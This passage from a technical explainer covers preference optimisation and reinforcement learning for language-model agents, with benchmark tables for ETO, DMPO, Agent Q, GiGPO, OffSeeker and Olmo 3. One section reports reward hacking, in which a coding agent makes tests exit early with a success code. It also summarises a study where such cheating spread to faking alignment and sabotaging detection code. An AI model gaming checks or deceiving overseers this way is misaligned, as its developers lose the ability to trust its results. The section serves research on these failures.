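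In theory, reinforcement learning can go far beyond what a base model is likely to write. With β = 0.001 and a reward of 1, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for the best policy is about $10^{434}$, enough to make almost any correct solution dominant. In practice, the policy must write a solution at least once before training can reinforce it. Training could get around this in steps, if success on moderately hard questions makes solutions to harder ones likely enough to appear in the next batch. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

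Yue and colleagues limited their conclusion to the methods and open models available in early 2025. They thought longer training, better exploration and tasks in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns might produce new abilities.

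## Training agents over many steps

Tasks with many turns of interaction change what the training method has to deal with. An agent is a language model that acts. It searches the web, clicks a button or runs a program, reads the result and acts again. One attempt at a task produces a trajectory:

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \dots, a_T)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$ (usually with some written reasoning), and $o_t$ is the environment's output. The state $s_t$ is everything before $a_t$.

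The replies are part of the text that the model reads, but the policy did not choose them. Their probabilities appear in both the policy's and the reference model's probability for the trajectory, so they cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau\mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Developers therefore mask the environment's tokens, which means that the loss counts only the tokens of the actions.

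Whether an agent has succeeded usually becomes clear only at the end of a task. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent had to buy a hair treatment in the colour option "3pc". The agent searched sensibly and found a suitable product, but bought it without selecting the option. It received a reward of 0.5, which didn't identify the step it had missed.

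Errors also build up. An agent that has only imitated experts can make a small mistake and land in a situation that no expert demonstration covers, where it is likely to make another. If it gets each action right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 14-step task only 49% of the time.

### When the normalising term cancels

The simplest way to apply DPO to an agent is to treat the whole trajectory as one long response. Two trajectories for the same task have the same $Z(x)$, which would cancel as before if the policy could set the probability of every trajectory. DPO's derivation assumes that it can, but an agent controls only its own actions, so the cancellation isn't guaranteed.

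Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked out when the shortcut is valid. At each step, the best policy has the familiar form, but with a separate normalising term for every state:

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected final reward, minus any later KL penalties, after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally from then on. The value of state $s$ is $V(s) = \beta\log Z(s)$. The implicit reward of a single action is $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$.

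Suppose that the environment always gives the same reply to the same action. The value of an action is then the value of the state it leads to. For a trajectory with two actions and a final reward $r$, the implicit rewards add up to

$$\big[V(s_2) - V(s_1)\big] + \big[r - V(s_2)\big] = r - V(s_1)$$

The intermediate value disappears, and $V(s_1)$ is the same for both trajectories in a pair because they start from the same task. DPO's loss is therefore exact in such environments for any number of steps.

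When replies are partly random, a further term remains:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

This term measures luck, or how much better the environment's replies turned out than the agent could have expected. It differs between the two trajectories, so it doesn't cancel.

A made-up example shows how random rewards can lead DPO to the wrong policy. An agent chooses between two websites, the reference model picks each half the time, and β = 1. The first website always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 20 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 2. The best policy under RLHF's objective chooses the second website 73% of the time. But that website usually gives nothing, so under the Bradley–Terry model it wins only 34% of comparisons with the first. DPO would learn to choose it 34% of the time, even with unlimited data.

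Xiong and colleagues applied DPO to agents that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. The same code normally gives the same output, so the luck term is zero. Over several rounds of new attempts, their methods raised the score of a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on MATH from 46.1% after SFT to 51.2%. For conversations with a person, whose replies vary, they advise estimating the luck term with a value network, which is one of the networks that DPO had made unnecessary.

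### DMPO's way around the problem

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from the same difficulty, that $Z(s)$ depends on the state. They conclude that it can't cancel over many turns, although the calculation above shows that it does when the replies are fixed. Their method, DMPO, changes what the KL penalty applies to. Instead of comparing the two models' choices in each state, it compares their occupancy measures. The occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of its steps in which a policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. The best occupancy measure would be

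$$d^*(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta}$$

There is now one $Z$ for all states, but it occurs once per step, so a trajectory of ten steps contains more copies of $\log Z$ than one of five. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's total reward by the sum of its discount factors, which leaves one copy on each side. The loss that results is DPO's with a weight on each action:

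$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DMPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T_w}\beta\,\phi(t,T_w)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^w\mid s_t^w)} - \sum_{t=1}^{T_l}\beta\,\phi(t,T_l)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^l\mid s_t^l)}\right)\right]$$

$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^{t-1}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t+1}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

For a trajectory with five actions, the weights are:

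| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.9 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| DMPO, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Early actions count most, which is useful when failed attempts end in repeated actions or meaningless text, because there is little to learn from these endings. In tests on WebShop, a simulated online shop, a small γ worked best when the data included these noisy attempts, and a larger γ worked best after the researchers had removed them.

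Shi and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the derivation. An agent's state includes its whole history, so it can reach a later state only by passing through the earlier ones. The best occupancy measure in the formula may violate this constraint, in which case no policy can achieve it. They therefore describe DMPO as a good approximation.

### ETO: pairing failures with successes

Before DMPO, Song and colleagues had already applied the ordinary DPO loss to whole trajectories. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), has four steps:

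1. SFT on expert trajectories produces a first agent.
2. The agent attempts every training task once.
3. Each attempt forms a pair with the expert trajectory for that task. The one with the higher reward is the chosen response, and the researchers discard ties.
4. DPO trains the agent on these pairs, and the new agent makes the next round of attempts.

They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on WebShop and two other simulated environments. In ScienceWorld, the agent carries out school science experiments through text commands, and in ALFWorld it does household tasks. Expert trajectories took about 5 turns in WebShop, 10 in ALFWorld and 14 in ScienceWorld. The table shows success rates, using kinds of task that did not occur in training for ScienceWorld and ALFWorld:

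| Agent | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no further training | 34.0% | 59.7% | 38.1% |
| Llama 2 7B after SFT | 33.0% | 73.5% | 67.2% |
| SFT with the agent's own successes added | 34.5% | 71.1% | 66.4% |
| PPO | 33.5% | 70.5% | 29.1% |
| ETO | 37.5% | 78.2% | 72.4% |

ETO scored highest in all three environments, while adding the agent's own successes to the SFT data hardly helped. The test sets are small, so ETO's gains over SFT amount to only 7 to 11 extra tasks in each column. The fall in PPO's ALFWorld score suggests that its training failed, so the table is weak evidence of how ETO compares with well-run reinforcement learning.

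Repeating the loop soon stopped helping. Scores in WebShop and ScienceWorld rose for two rounds, then fell. In ALFWorld, the agent was already worse after the second round than after SFT. Song and colleagues think the agent overfitted to the tasks and expert trajectories, which stayed the same in every round.

ETO also depended on having an expert. Without SFT on expert trajectories, training on pairs of the untrained model's own attempts lowered its average WebShop reward from 17.9 to 12.5 out of 100, apparently because comparing two bad attempts teaches an agent little about what a good one looks like. When the model was first trained to imitate its own best attempts, the reward rose to 48.4, and DPO then raised it to 51.2.

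Shi and colleagues later tested DMPO in the same environments. With noisy failed attempts, it beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, but its average lead across all ten was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. With cleaner attempts, DMPO scored 0.724 on ScienceWorld's familiar tasks, compared with 0.685 for ETO when Shi and colleagues ran it. Song and colleagues had reported 0.738 for ETO on those tasks, so the gap between the two ETO runs was larger than DMPO's lead. DMPO had a clearer advantage when failed attempts were long, because DPO's scores dropped quickly as the attempts got longer and DMPO's did not.

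### Agent Q: pairs for single steps

Comparing two actions taken in the same state assigns credit more precisely than comparing whole trajectories. Step-DPO does this in mathematics. Both actions also share the same $Z(s)$, so it cancels even if the environment is random. The difficulty is finding out which action is better.

Song and colleagues tried a simple way to compare single actions in WebShop. The agent followed the expert for some steps, then chose the next action itself and continued to the end. They used the final reward to judge whether its action or the expert's was better. With ETO's usual settings, the average reward fell to 8.3, compared with 63.1 after SFT and 67.4 for ETO. A lower learning rate and a higher β raised it only to 62.8. Song and colleagues suspect that the labels were inaccurate, because a mistake after a good action can ruin the attempt.

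*Agent Q* (2024) estimates the quality of actions more carefully, using Monte Carlo tree search. From a given state, the search tries several actions, follows each attempt to its end, and uses the outcomes to estimate each action's value. The method combines these estimates with an AI model's judgement of the intermediate steps, then trains the agent with DPO on pairs of better and worse actions.

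The main test was booking a table through OpenTable, a restaurant reservation website. It takes almost twice as many steps as WebShop. The agents had these success rates:

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 67.2% |
| DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
| DPO on steps, values from final outcomes only | 75.2% |
| DPO on steps, with AI judgements as well | 81.7% |
| The same agent, with tree search while booking | 95.4% |

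Moving from whole trajectories to single steps added 3.4 points, and the AI judgements added another 6.5. The agent in the last row also uses tree search, which takes extra computation for every booking. Tree search alone raised the agent in the first row to 84.3%, which means that much of the final result comes from search rather than training. Search also requires the agent to return to an earlier state and try another action. This is easy in a simulator, but on a live website the agent may already have done something it can't easily undo, such as sending an email or paying for something.

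Later methods use units longer than a single action but shorter than a whole trajectory. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes SDPO, which compares key segments of an interaction, and HPL, which divides long trajectories into groups of related actions.

### GRPO over many turns

GRPO needs few changes to train an agent. Each group consists of several attempts at the same task, and as *TAPO* (2026) explains, every action in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. Random outcomes, which bias DPO, are less of a problem for GRPO. Two attempts with the same actions may get different rewards, but over many attempts the rewards average out to the expected value in the objective.

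The weakness is again credit assignment, because training on a failed attempt makes its good actions less likely along with the bad ones. Running new attempts from every intermediate state would show which actions helped, but *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) rejects this as requiring too much computation. Its method, GiGPO, relies on the fact that attempts at the same task often pass through the same state. After the attempts end, GiGPO finds these repeated states, called anchor states, and compares the actions the agent took in each one, which requires no additional attempts.

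Each action gets an advantage with two parts:

$$A(a_t) = A^{E}(\tau) + \omega\,A^{S}(a_t)$$

$A^E$ is the usual GRPO advantage of the whole trajectory. $A^S$ uses the same formula to compare the action's return with the returns of the other actions from the same anchor state. An action's return is the reward that follows it, discounted for each step of delay. The coefficient ω sets the weight of the step-level term $A^S$.

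Suppose an agent attempts a shopping task four times and always reaches the same page of search results:

- Attempt 1 opens the right product and buys it.
- Attempt 2 opens a wrong product, goes back to the results, opens the right one and buys it.
- Attempt 3 opens the wrong product and buys it.
- Attempt 4 moves to the next page and gives up.

The first two attempts get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. With a discount of 0.9 per step and ω = 1, the five actions taken on the results page get these advantages:

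| Action on the results page | Return | Trajectory part | Step part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt 1: open right product | 0.90 | +1 | +0.94 | +1.94 |
| Attempt 2: open wrong product | 0.73 | +1 | +0.53 | +1.53 |
| Attempt 2: open right product | 0.90 | +1 | +0.94 | +1.94 |
| Attempt 3: open wrong product | 0 | −1 | −1.21 | −2.21 |
| Attempt 4: next page | 0 | −1 | −1.21 | −2.21 |

GRPO would give both clicks in attempt 2 the same credit, +1. GiGPO gives the wrong click less credit than the right one, though the wrong click's total is still positive because the agent recovered. Averaged over attempts 2 and 3, opening the wrong product gets 0 under GRPO and −0.34 under GiGPO, so only GiGPO discourages it.

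GiGPO depends on states recurring. If a state occurs only once, its group has a single member, the step part is zero and GiGPO reduces to GRPO for that step. Simulated shops and households have a limited number of pages and rooms, so repeats are common. An agent that writes its own code or search queries rarely sees the same state twice, unless the program treats similar states as equal.

By 2026, researchers were using GiGPO as a standard baseline. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) trains agents of 3 and 7 billion parameters with both GRPO and GiGPO, using eight attempts per task. *State2State* (2026) proposes an extra training stage before reinforcement learning and uses GiGPO to test whether that stage still helps when the reinforcement learning already assigns credit to individual steps.

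### The price of long attempts

Online training is more expensive for agents because each attempt involves waiting for external systems to respond. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *OffSeeker* with a research agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with GRPO after SFT, using 64 H20 GPUs, a batch size of 128 and eight attempts per task.

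Each training step took 20 to 30 minutes, so 50 steps took 17 to 25 hours. The searches cost about $350, at $1 per 1,000. The run used 1,070 to 1,600 GPU-hours, which even at $1 an hour would have cost several times as much as the searches. Fifty steps is also a short run. Zhou and colleagues estimate search costs of more than $2,900 for WebExplorer and more than $4,300 for DeepDive, two other research agents.

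Sending many searches at once can also exceed a provider's limits. An attempt may then fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's actions, so the agent learns from a misleading reward. Zhou and colleagues stopped any task still running after ten minutes and counted it as a failure, which avoids long waits but also penalises an agent for being thorough.

In the simplest form of online training, each update waits for the slowest attempt in the batch. If most attempts finish in three minutes and one takes ten, most of the hardware is idle for seven minutes. Asynchronous training avoids this by updating the policy with whichever attempts have finished while others continue. The drawback is that some of the data come from older versions of the policy. ASearcher, a search agent from 2025, was trained this way.

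Lanchantin and colleagues found that training on slightly outdated answers did no harm in mathematics, but over a long trajectory, small differences between the policy that generated the data and the current policy can compound. If updates have raised the probability of each token in a 5,000-token trajectory by only 0.1%, the whole trajectory is now about 148 times as probable. Clipping each token's ratio would not correct this, because each change is too small to trigger the clip. The policy may therefore train on situations that it would now reach much more or less often than they appear in the data. Developers can limit this by discarding attempts that began too many updates ago, but this wastes the work that went into them.

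### OffSeeker: a research agent without online training

Zhou and colleagues argue that a good research agent doesn't need online reinforcement learning. They generated 66,000 questions that require many searches, collected 33,000 successful trajectories from stronger models, and used the trajectories for SFT on Qwen3-8B. The resulting agent attempted each task several times, and a language model scored each attempt for qualities such as logical consistency and factual accuracy. They paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task. After removing pairs without a clear difference in score, they had about 21,000 pairs for DPO.

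These pairs are fixed, but they come from the SFT agent's own attempts, which had also worked better in Tang and colleagues' offline tests.

The table compares the agent, OffSeeker, with others that have been through online reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages on six tests of web research and difficult questions:

| Agent | Training after SFT | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | HLE | XBench-DeepSearch | WebWalkerQA |
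|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | none | 47.6 | 24.2 | 10.6 | 11.7 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| OffSeeker-8B | DPO | 51.5 | 26.6 | 12.8 | 13.8 | 49.0 | 61.7 |
| WebExplorer-8B | online | 47.6 | 31.8 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepDive-9B | online | – | 15.1 | 6.3 | – | 38.0 | – |
| WebSailor-32B | online | 53.2 | 25.5 | 10.5 | – | 53.3 | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | none | 66.0 | 28.3 | 24.4 | 23.9 | – | – |
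| WebSailor-v2-30B | online | 74.1 | 44.1 | 35.3 | 30.6 | – | – |

OffSeeker did about as well as WebExplorer, the strongest online-trained agent of its size, with each ahead on three tests. It also roughly matched WebSailor-32B, which is four times as large. These results support the modest claim that offline training can produce a competitive small agent.

The claim that OffSeeker rivals 30-billion-parameter systems is harder to accept, because WebSailor-v2 is far ahead on all four tests that both agents took, although it activates only about 3 billion parameters for each token. WebSailor-v2 is also the best evidence in the table for online training. Reinforcement learning raised its scores by 6.7 to 15.8 points, while DPO raised OffSeeker's by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Online training doesn't always help this much, since DeepDive's scores changed by between −0.6 and +3.0 points.

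SFT on trajectories from stronger models produced most of OffSeeker's performance. DPO's contribution is small but probably real, because it improved all six scores for the 8-billion-parameter model and both scores reported for the 4- and 14-billion-parameter versions. Any single gain is less certain. The text-only part of GAIA has 103 questions, so a rise of 3.9 points means four more correct answers.

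Zhou and colleagues put the search cost of training OffSeeker at zero, but this excludes the cost of creating the data. Attempting each of the 66,000 questions once, with the average of 11.2 tool calls, would cost up to about $740 if every call were a search. That is about twice as much as their GRPO run. The saving goes to other groups, who can download the data and train on it without running any searches.

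### When agents learn to cheat

Every training method needs a way to judge whether an attempt succeeded. If a model gets a high reward without doing the intended task, this is called reward hacking. Checking only a final number leaves little room for this, but an agent that can edit files and run programs may be able to interfere with the check. For example, a coding agent can make the test program exit early with a code that signals success, and then receive a reward for a problem it hasn't solved.

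In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when its training rewards such tricks. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at the same time began to behave badly in tests that had nothing to do with passing a check. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with people who had harmful goals, and tried to sabotage code for research on detecting this kind of behaviour.

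After ordinary safety training with chat prompts, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved in some agent tasks. Preventing the cheating fixed this, as did more varied safety training. When the researchers instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the bad behaviour no longer spread to other situations. This suggests that the spread came partly from the model learning to do something it classified as wrong. The researchers had told the model about the tricks and chosen vulnerable tasks, so the experiment shows that such a spread can happen, but not how often it does in normal training.

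An agent in online training can find a new trick, get rewarded for it and repeat it thousands of times before anyone notices. Using DPO on a fixed set of preference pairs would avoid this part of the problem, because the agent doesn't act during training and so can't discover new tricks and have them reinforced. Developers can also inspect the pairs before training and reject an attempt that passed the tests by cheating, because the chosen response doesn't have to be the one with the highest reward.

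But the quality of the pairs depends on how accurately the attempts are judged. ETO ranks trajectories by the environment's reward, so an attempt that exploited a flaw in the reward would become the chosen response. OffSeeker's judge reads the attempts and might notice fabricated evidence that a check of the final answer would miss, but an agent's persuasive account of its work could also mislead the judge. Generating new pairs in each round restores the online loop, which gives the agent a chance to exploit the judge's errors. MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning, so their experiments don't show whether DPO on pairs that favour cheating would cause the same wider misbehaviour.

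## Olmo 3 and the place of DPO in the recipes of 2025 and 2026

Many developers of open models now use SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in sequence instead of choosing between them. Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, is the best case to study because the institute also published its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) reports benchmark scores after every stage, so readers can see what DPO added.

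### Tülu 3

The order of the stages comes from Tülu 3, which the same institute built on Llama 3's base models in 2024. Lambert, who worked on both projects, says the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" also comes from Tülu 3.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Tülu 3 team made its preference pairs. Strong language models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, answered 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the answers. For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen response and a lower-scoring one the rejected response. The scoring alone cost about $10,000.

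DPO on these pairs raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.0. Its GSM8K score rose by 8.2 points, whereas DPO had lowered the largest Tülu 2 model's score on that test by 1.5 points. The institute followed the same practices for its next models, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025).

### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues asked whether DPO needs such strong models. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a preference pair can improve a model that already writes better answers than both responses in the pair, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some useful way.

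They first tested this on something easy to count, the number of bold headings in an answer. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer, and they trained it on answers with only two or three:

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, both answers with 3 headings | 6.1 |

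SFT trained the model to write close to three headings, while DPO trained it to prefer more headings. After DPO, the model turned nearly every word into a heading, which also shows how far DPO can overshoot.

The main experiment started from Tülu 3's SFT model and used the same prompts, but both responses came from small models. The larger model's response was always treated as the chosen one, so no judge was needed. GPT-4o also picked the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs made with the two larger Qwen models in the table.

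| Preference pairs | Average score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's own pairs | several strong models | 63.0 |

The best of the low-compute datasets matched Tülu 3's, and generating its responses took about 6% as much computation. However, the Qwen 3B model was weak on average but scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the SFT model's 31.2, so some of the improvement may be ordinary learning from a better teacher. The Llama pairs are stronger evidence on GSM8K, where they raised the score from 76.0 to 81.5, although the model that wrote the chosen responses scored 75.7.

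In the strictest test, Llama 3.1 8B was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The effect therefore seems real, but it was small when the chosen responses were no better than what the model could already write.

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. The classifier is a vector, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between this vector and the ideal one. A made-up example in three dimensions shows the idea:

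| Classifier | Vector | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | (1, 0, 0) | 100% |
| Student | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 80% |
| Better teacher | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 59% |
| Worse teacher | (0, 0, 1) | 50% |
| Student plus better teacher | (1.08, 0.6, 0.96) | 74% |
| Student plus the difference between the teachers | (1.08, 0.6, −0.04) | 84% |

Moving towards the better teacher makes the student worse, because the student picks up that teacher's large error in the third coordinate. Both teachers make nearly the same error, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it, and the difference moves the student in the right direction. The teachers' errors could still do harm if they lined up with the student's own, but the proof shows this is rare when the vectors have many dimensions.

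Improving the chosen response doesn't always help. Geng and colleagues paired responses from seven Qwen models in all 21 combinations. Results improved as the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses widened to about 0.55 points, as scored by GPT-4o on a five-point scale, then levelled off. But when the chosen responses came from the 72B model and the rejected ones from the 14B or 32B model, DPO made the student worse. Both responses became less likely during training. The researchers suspect that the student was unlearning good behaviour, since even the rejected responses were much better than its own.

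### The three stages of Olmo 3 Think

Olmo 3 comes in two main versions, each with 7 or 32 billion parameters. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, while Instruct answers directly. The 32-billion-parameter Think model went through these stages:

1. SFT on about 2.25 million examples, for two passes. Other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the reasoning.
2. DPO on 200,000 pairs, for one pass. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones, following the delta learning rule.
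3. Reinforcement learning on about 105,000 prompts. Programs checked the answers in mathematics, coding and instruction following, and a language model scored the chat answers.

The last stage used GRPO with several fixes from DAPO and Dr. GRPO. It had no KL penalty, averaged the loss over all tokens and did not divide the advantages by their standard deviation. Training for the first release, Olmo 3, stopped after 750 steps. The institute then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1.

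| Test | SFT | DPO | RL, 750 steps | RL, 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
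| AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended questions) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

DPO added an average of 2.0 points across the 17 scores that Ettinger and colleagues list for this model. The first 750 steps of reinforcement learning added 1.7 points, and the extension added another 2.9. DPO helped most with open-ended questions and programming, but made the model slightly worse at following precise instructions. Reinforcement learning more than made up for that loss, but it also eliminated DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2.

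Lambert says the long run took about 28 days on 224 GPUs. That is roughly 150,000 GPU-hours, or $300,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume. Most of the GPUs were generating answers. Scores were still rising when the institute had to stop the run.

### How much DPO contributed

DPO made a much larger difference to the Instruct model. Its training used about 2.15 million examples for SFT, 260,000 pairs for DPO and 172,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. These are the scores with 32 billion parameters:

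| Test | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| ZebraLogic | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFBench | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

Across all 20 scores, DPO added 9.3 points on average and reinforcement learning added 4.8. More than two thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from two years of the AIME competition. One possible reason for DPO's large effect is that the institute started Instruct from the Think model's SFT checkpoint. Training Instruct to give short answers may have suppressed reasoning skills that DPO then restored.

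Scores after each stage can still mislead, because whichever method comes first gets the easy gains. Ettinger and colleagues therefore ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without DPO beforehand. These are averages over ten tests:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 |

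DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so the model seems to learn mostly different things from the two stages. But each result comes from a single evaluation run, and a third of the 2.2 points comes from GPQA, the noisiest of the institute's tests.

The team also tried SFT on the chosen responses alone. In an earlier 7-billion-parameter version, this lowered the average from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the responses were worse than the SFT data the model had already seen. Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on these tests, so the model was failing to learn from a more capable teacher. This differs somewhat from the situation Geng and colleagues had studied.

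DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often fails to do this, but DPO had an advantage here because its pairs contained a stronger model's solutions.

### Making the pairs different enough

The Instruct team first tried to improve its older preference data by using better models to write and judge the responses. This brought no gain, apparently because nearly all the new responses were good and the pairs had too little contrast. The team then made the rejected responses worse on purpose. The table shows averages over nine tests for a 7-billion-parameter model:

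| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| OLMo 2's pairs | 55.5 |
| Newer models and a better judge | 55.4 |
| Weak models added to the pool | 56.3 |
| Worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Delta learning pairs only | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

Combining both kinds of pair worked best, although about 70% of the last improvement came from one reasoning test, BBH. These results qualify Razin and colleagues' finding that pairs of similar responses cause likelihood displacement. Similarity is a problem for DPO even when displacement isn't the main concern, because the model learns little from two equally good answers.

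Larger models also write longer answers. In a fifth of the delta learning pairs, the chosen response was more than 564 tokens longer than the rejected one. For chat prompts, the team kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens. This shortened the model's answers and lowered its mathematics scores after DPO, but the model was better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues think this is because the 7-billion-parameter model was limited to about 8,000 tokens per answer in that stage, and a concise model could make better use of those tokens.

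More preference pairs did not always help either. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and ZebraLogic stopped improving after 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while the AIME score was still rising, so the team treated dataset size as a setting to tune, much like the learning rate.

### Other recipes with DPO

Lambert lists three other open models from the second half of 2025 whose developers used DPO or a close relative.

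Hugging Face's SmolLM3 had the simplest recipe, with DPO on reasoning traces after SFT. According to Ettinger and colleagues, its developers didn't use reinforcement learning.

For Nemotron 3, NVIDIA combined DPO with binary classifier optimisation in a single offline stage. Like KTO, the classifier loss treats each response on its own as good or bad. NVIDIA scored the data with a reward model that writes out its judgement as text.

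Liquid AI trained LFM2 with length-normalised DPO on semi-online data, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Length normalisation divides each response's change in log-probability by its number of tokens. If the log-probability of a 200-token chosen response rises by 10 and that of a 100-token rejected response falls by 5, the changes become +0.05 and −0.05 per token. Unlike SimPO, this method keeps the reference model.

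These examples show that DPO remained in use, but without scores for each stage they don't show how much it helped.

### Distillation on the student's own answers

Olmo 3's DPO stage is partly a form of distillation, which means training a student model on the output of a teacher. The teacher's answers are fixed, so they don't show the student how to recover from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation deals with this by letting the student write the answers. The teacher then computes the probability that it would have given to each token, and training minimises

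$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

This is RLHF's KL penalty, but with the teacher in place of the reference model and without a reward. If the student gives a token a probability of 60% and the teacher gives it 6%, the term is log(0.6/0.06), or 2.3, and training makes the token less likely. If the student gives it 20% and the teacher 80%, the term is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.4, and training makes it more likely.

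The student therefore gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives one score to the whole answer. But the method needs a good teacher whose token probabilities are available. The objective is also lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly, so it does not push the student to surpass the teacher.

In their 2026 survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues argue that distillation can carry skills from one training stage or model to the next, as well as produce small models. They describe recent systems as combinations of offline training, preference optimisation and online reinforcement learning, with transfer from a teacher model in later stages. Ettinger and colleagues think distillation from Qwen's largest model is the main reason the smaller Qwen 3 models outperform Olmo 3 7B on knowledge tests. On MMLU, Qwen 3 8B scored 85.4 and Olmo 3 7B scored 77.8.

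### Whether the best models need DPO

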